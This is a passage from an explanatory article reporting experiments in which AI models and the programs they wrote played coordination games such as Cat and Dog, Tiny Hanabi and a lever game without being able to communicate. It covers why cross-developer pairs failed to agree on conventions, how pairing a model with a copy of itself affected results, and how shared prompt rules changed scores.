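| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

When paired across developers, the programs did about as well as strangers assigning meanings at random, and much worse than if they had removed the wall. Only GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote programs that did well when paired with others by the same model. These same-model scores are very uncertain, though, because each comes from only three pairs of programs.

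Every model had a complete description of the game, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain their failure. In a version where the models chose each move themselves, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then decided that "on" would usually mean cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that it was natural for "on" to mean dog.

Human text seems to have given the models too many ways to order the options. A model might put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which makes "on" mean cat. Or it might put "off" before "on", as with 0 and 1, which makes "off" mean cat. Both orders are common, and a model has no information about which one its partner will use. Even alphabetical order depends on the language, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

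#### When familiar orderings help

Agents can also coordinate very well through a shared sense of order. In a small card game called Tiny Hanabi, the first player's action can signal which of two cards that player holds. Hayler and colleagues changed the rewards so that either of two opposite codes earned 10 and a safe option earned 8. Most programs independently matched action A with card 1 and action C with card 2. Pairs from different developers averaged 9.53, more than the safe option would have earned.

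In the original version of the game, only the opposite code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, always gives a reward of 10. Agents without any sense of alphabetical order could therefore identify the best plan from the rewards and agree on it. The pairs averaged only 6.48 in this version, because some programs followed the rewards and others followed the alphabet.

A version of the lever game produced a similar conflict. One lever gave a reward of 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another had a big red arrow on it. Either choice would work if both players made it. Gemini 3 Pro chose the lever with the higher reward every time, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs.

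The models were better at reading hints based on likeness. In a card game where one player hints at a card in the other's hand, models choosing their own moves did about as well as people. In the hardest situations, the hint shared no feature with the right card, and the guesser had to reason that a matching card would have called for a different hint. The models still guessed correctly 92% of the time. Programs that models wrote in advance did badly because they relied on rules based on things such as a card's position in the hand.

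#### Playing with a copy

A model paired with a copy of itself has as strong a common prior as two agents can have, since their weights are identical. But when the researchers told models that their partner in Cat and Dog was a copy, coordination got worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. The rest of the time it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information about the animal. The model acted as though it shared a natural convention with its copy, even though it had no consistent convention.

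More capable models don't reliably do better. Small models such as Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall in the standard game, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so at most 11% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at its lowest reasoning setting but did so 74% of the time at its highest.

#### Giving models a common rule

Developers can also supply a common prior in writing. Hayler and colleagues added prompt instructions to avoid any signal that an equally good alternative could replace. Four models from different developers then scored exactly 5 with every partner, including copies of themselves, though each pair played only five games. Among the programs, the average score across developers rose from −0.51 to 4.46.

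The same instructions lowered scores when the players had time to develop a convention. In a ten-round version of the game, a pair can agree on a meaning in the early rounds and use it for the rest. Without the instructions, GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points with a copy of itself and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96. With the instructions, both models took the safe option in every round and scored 50.
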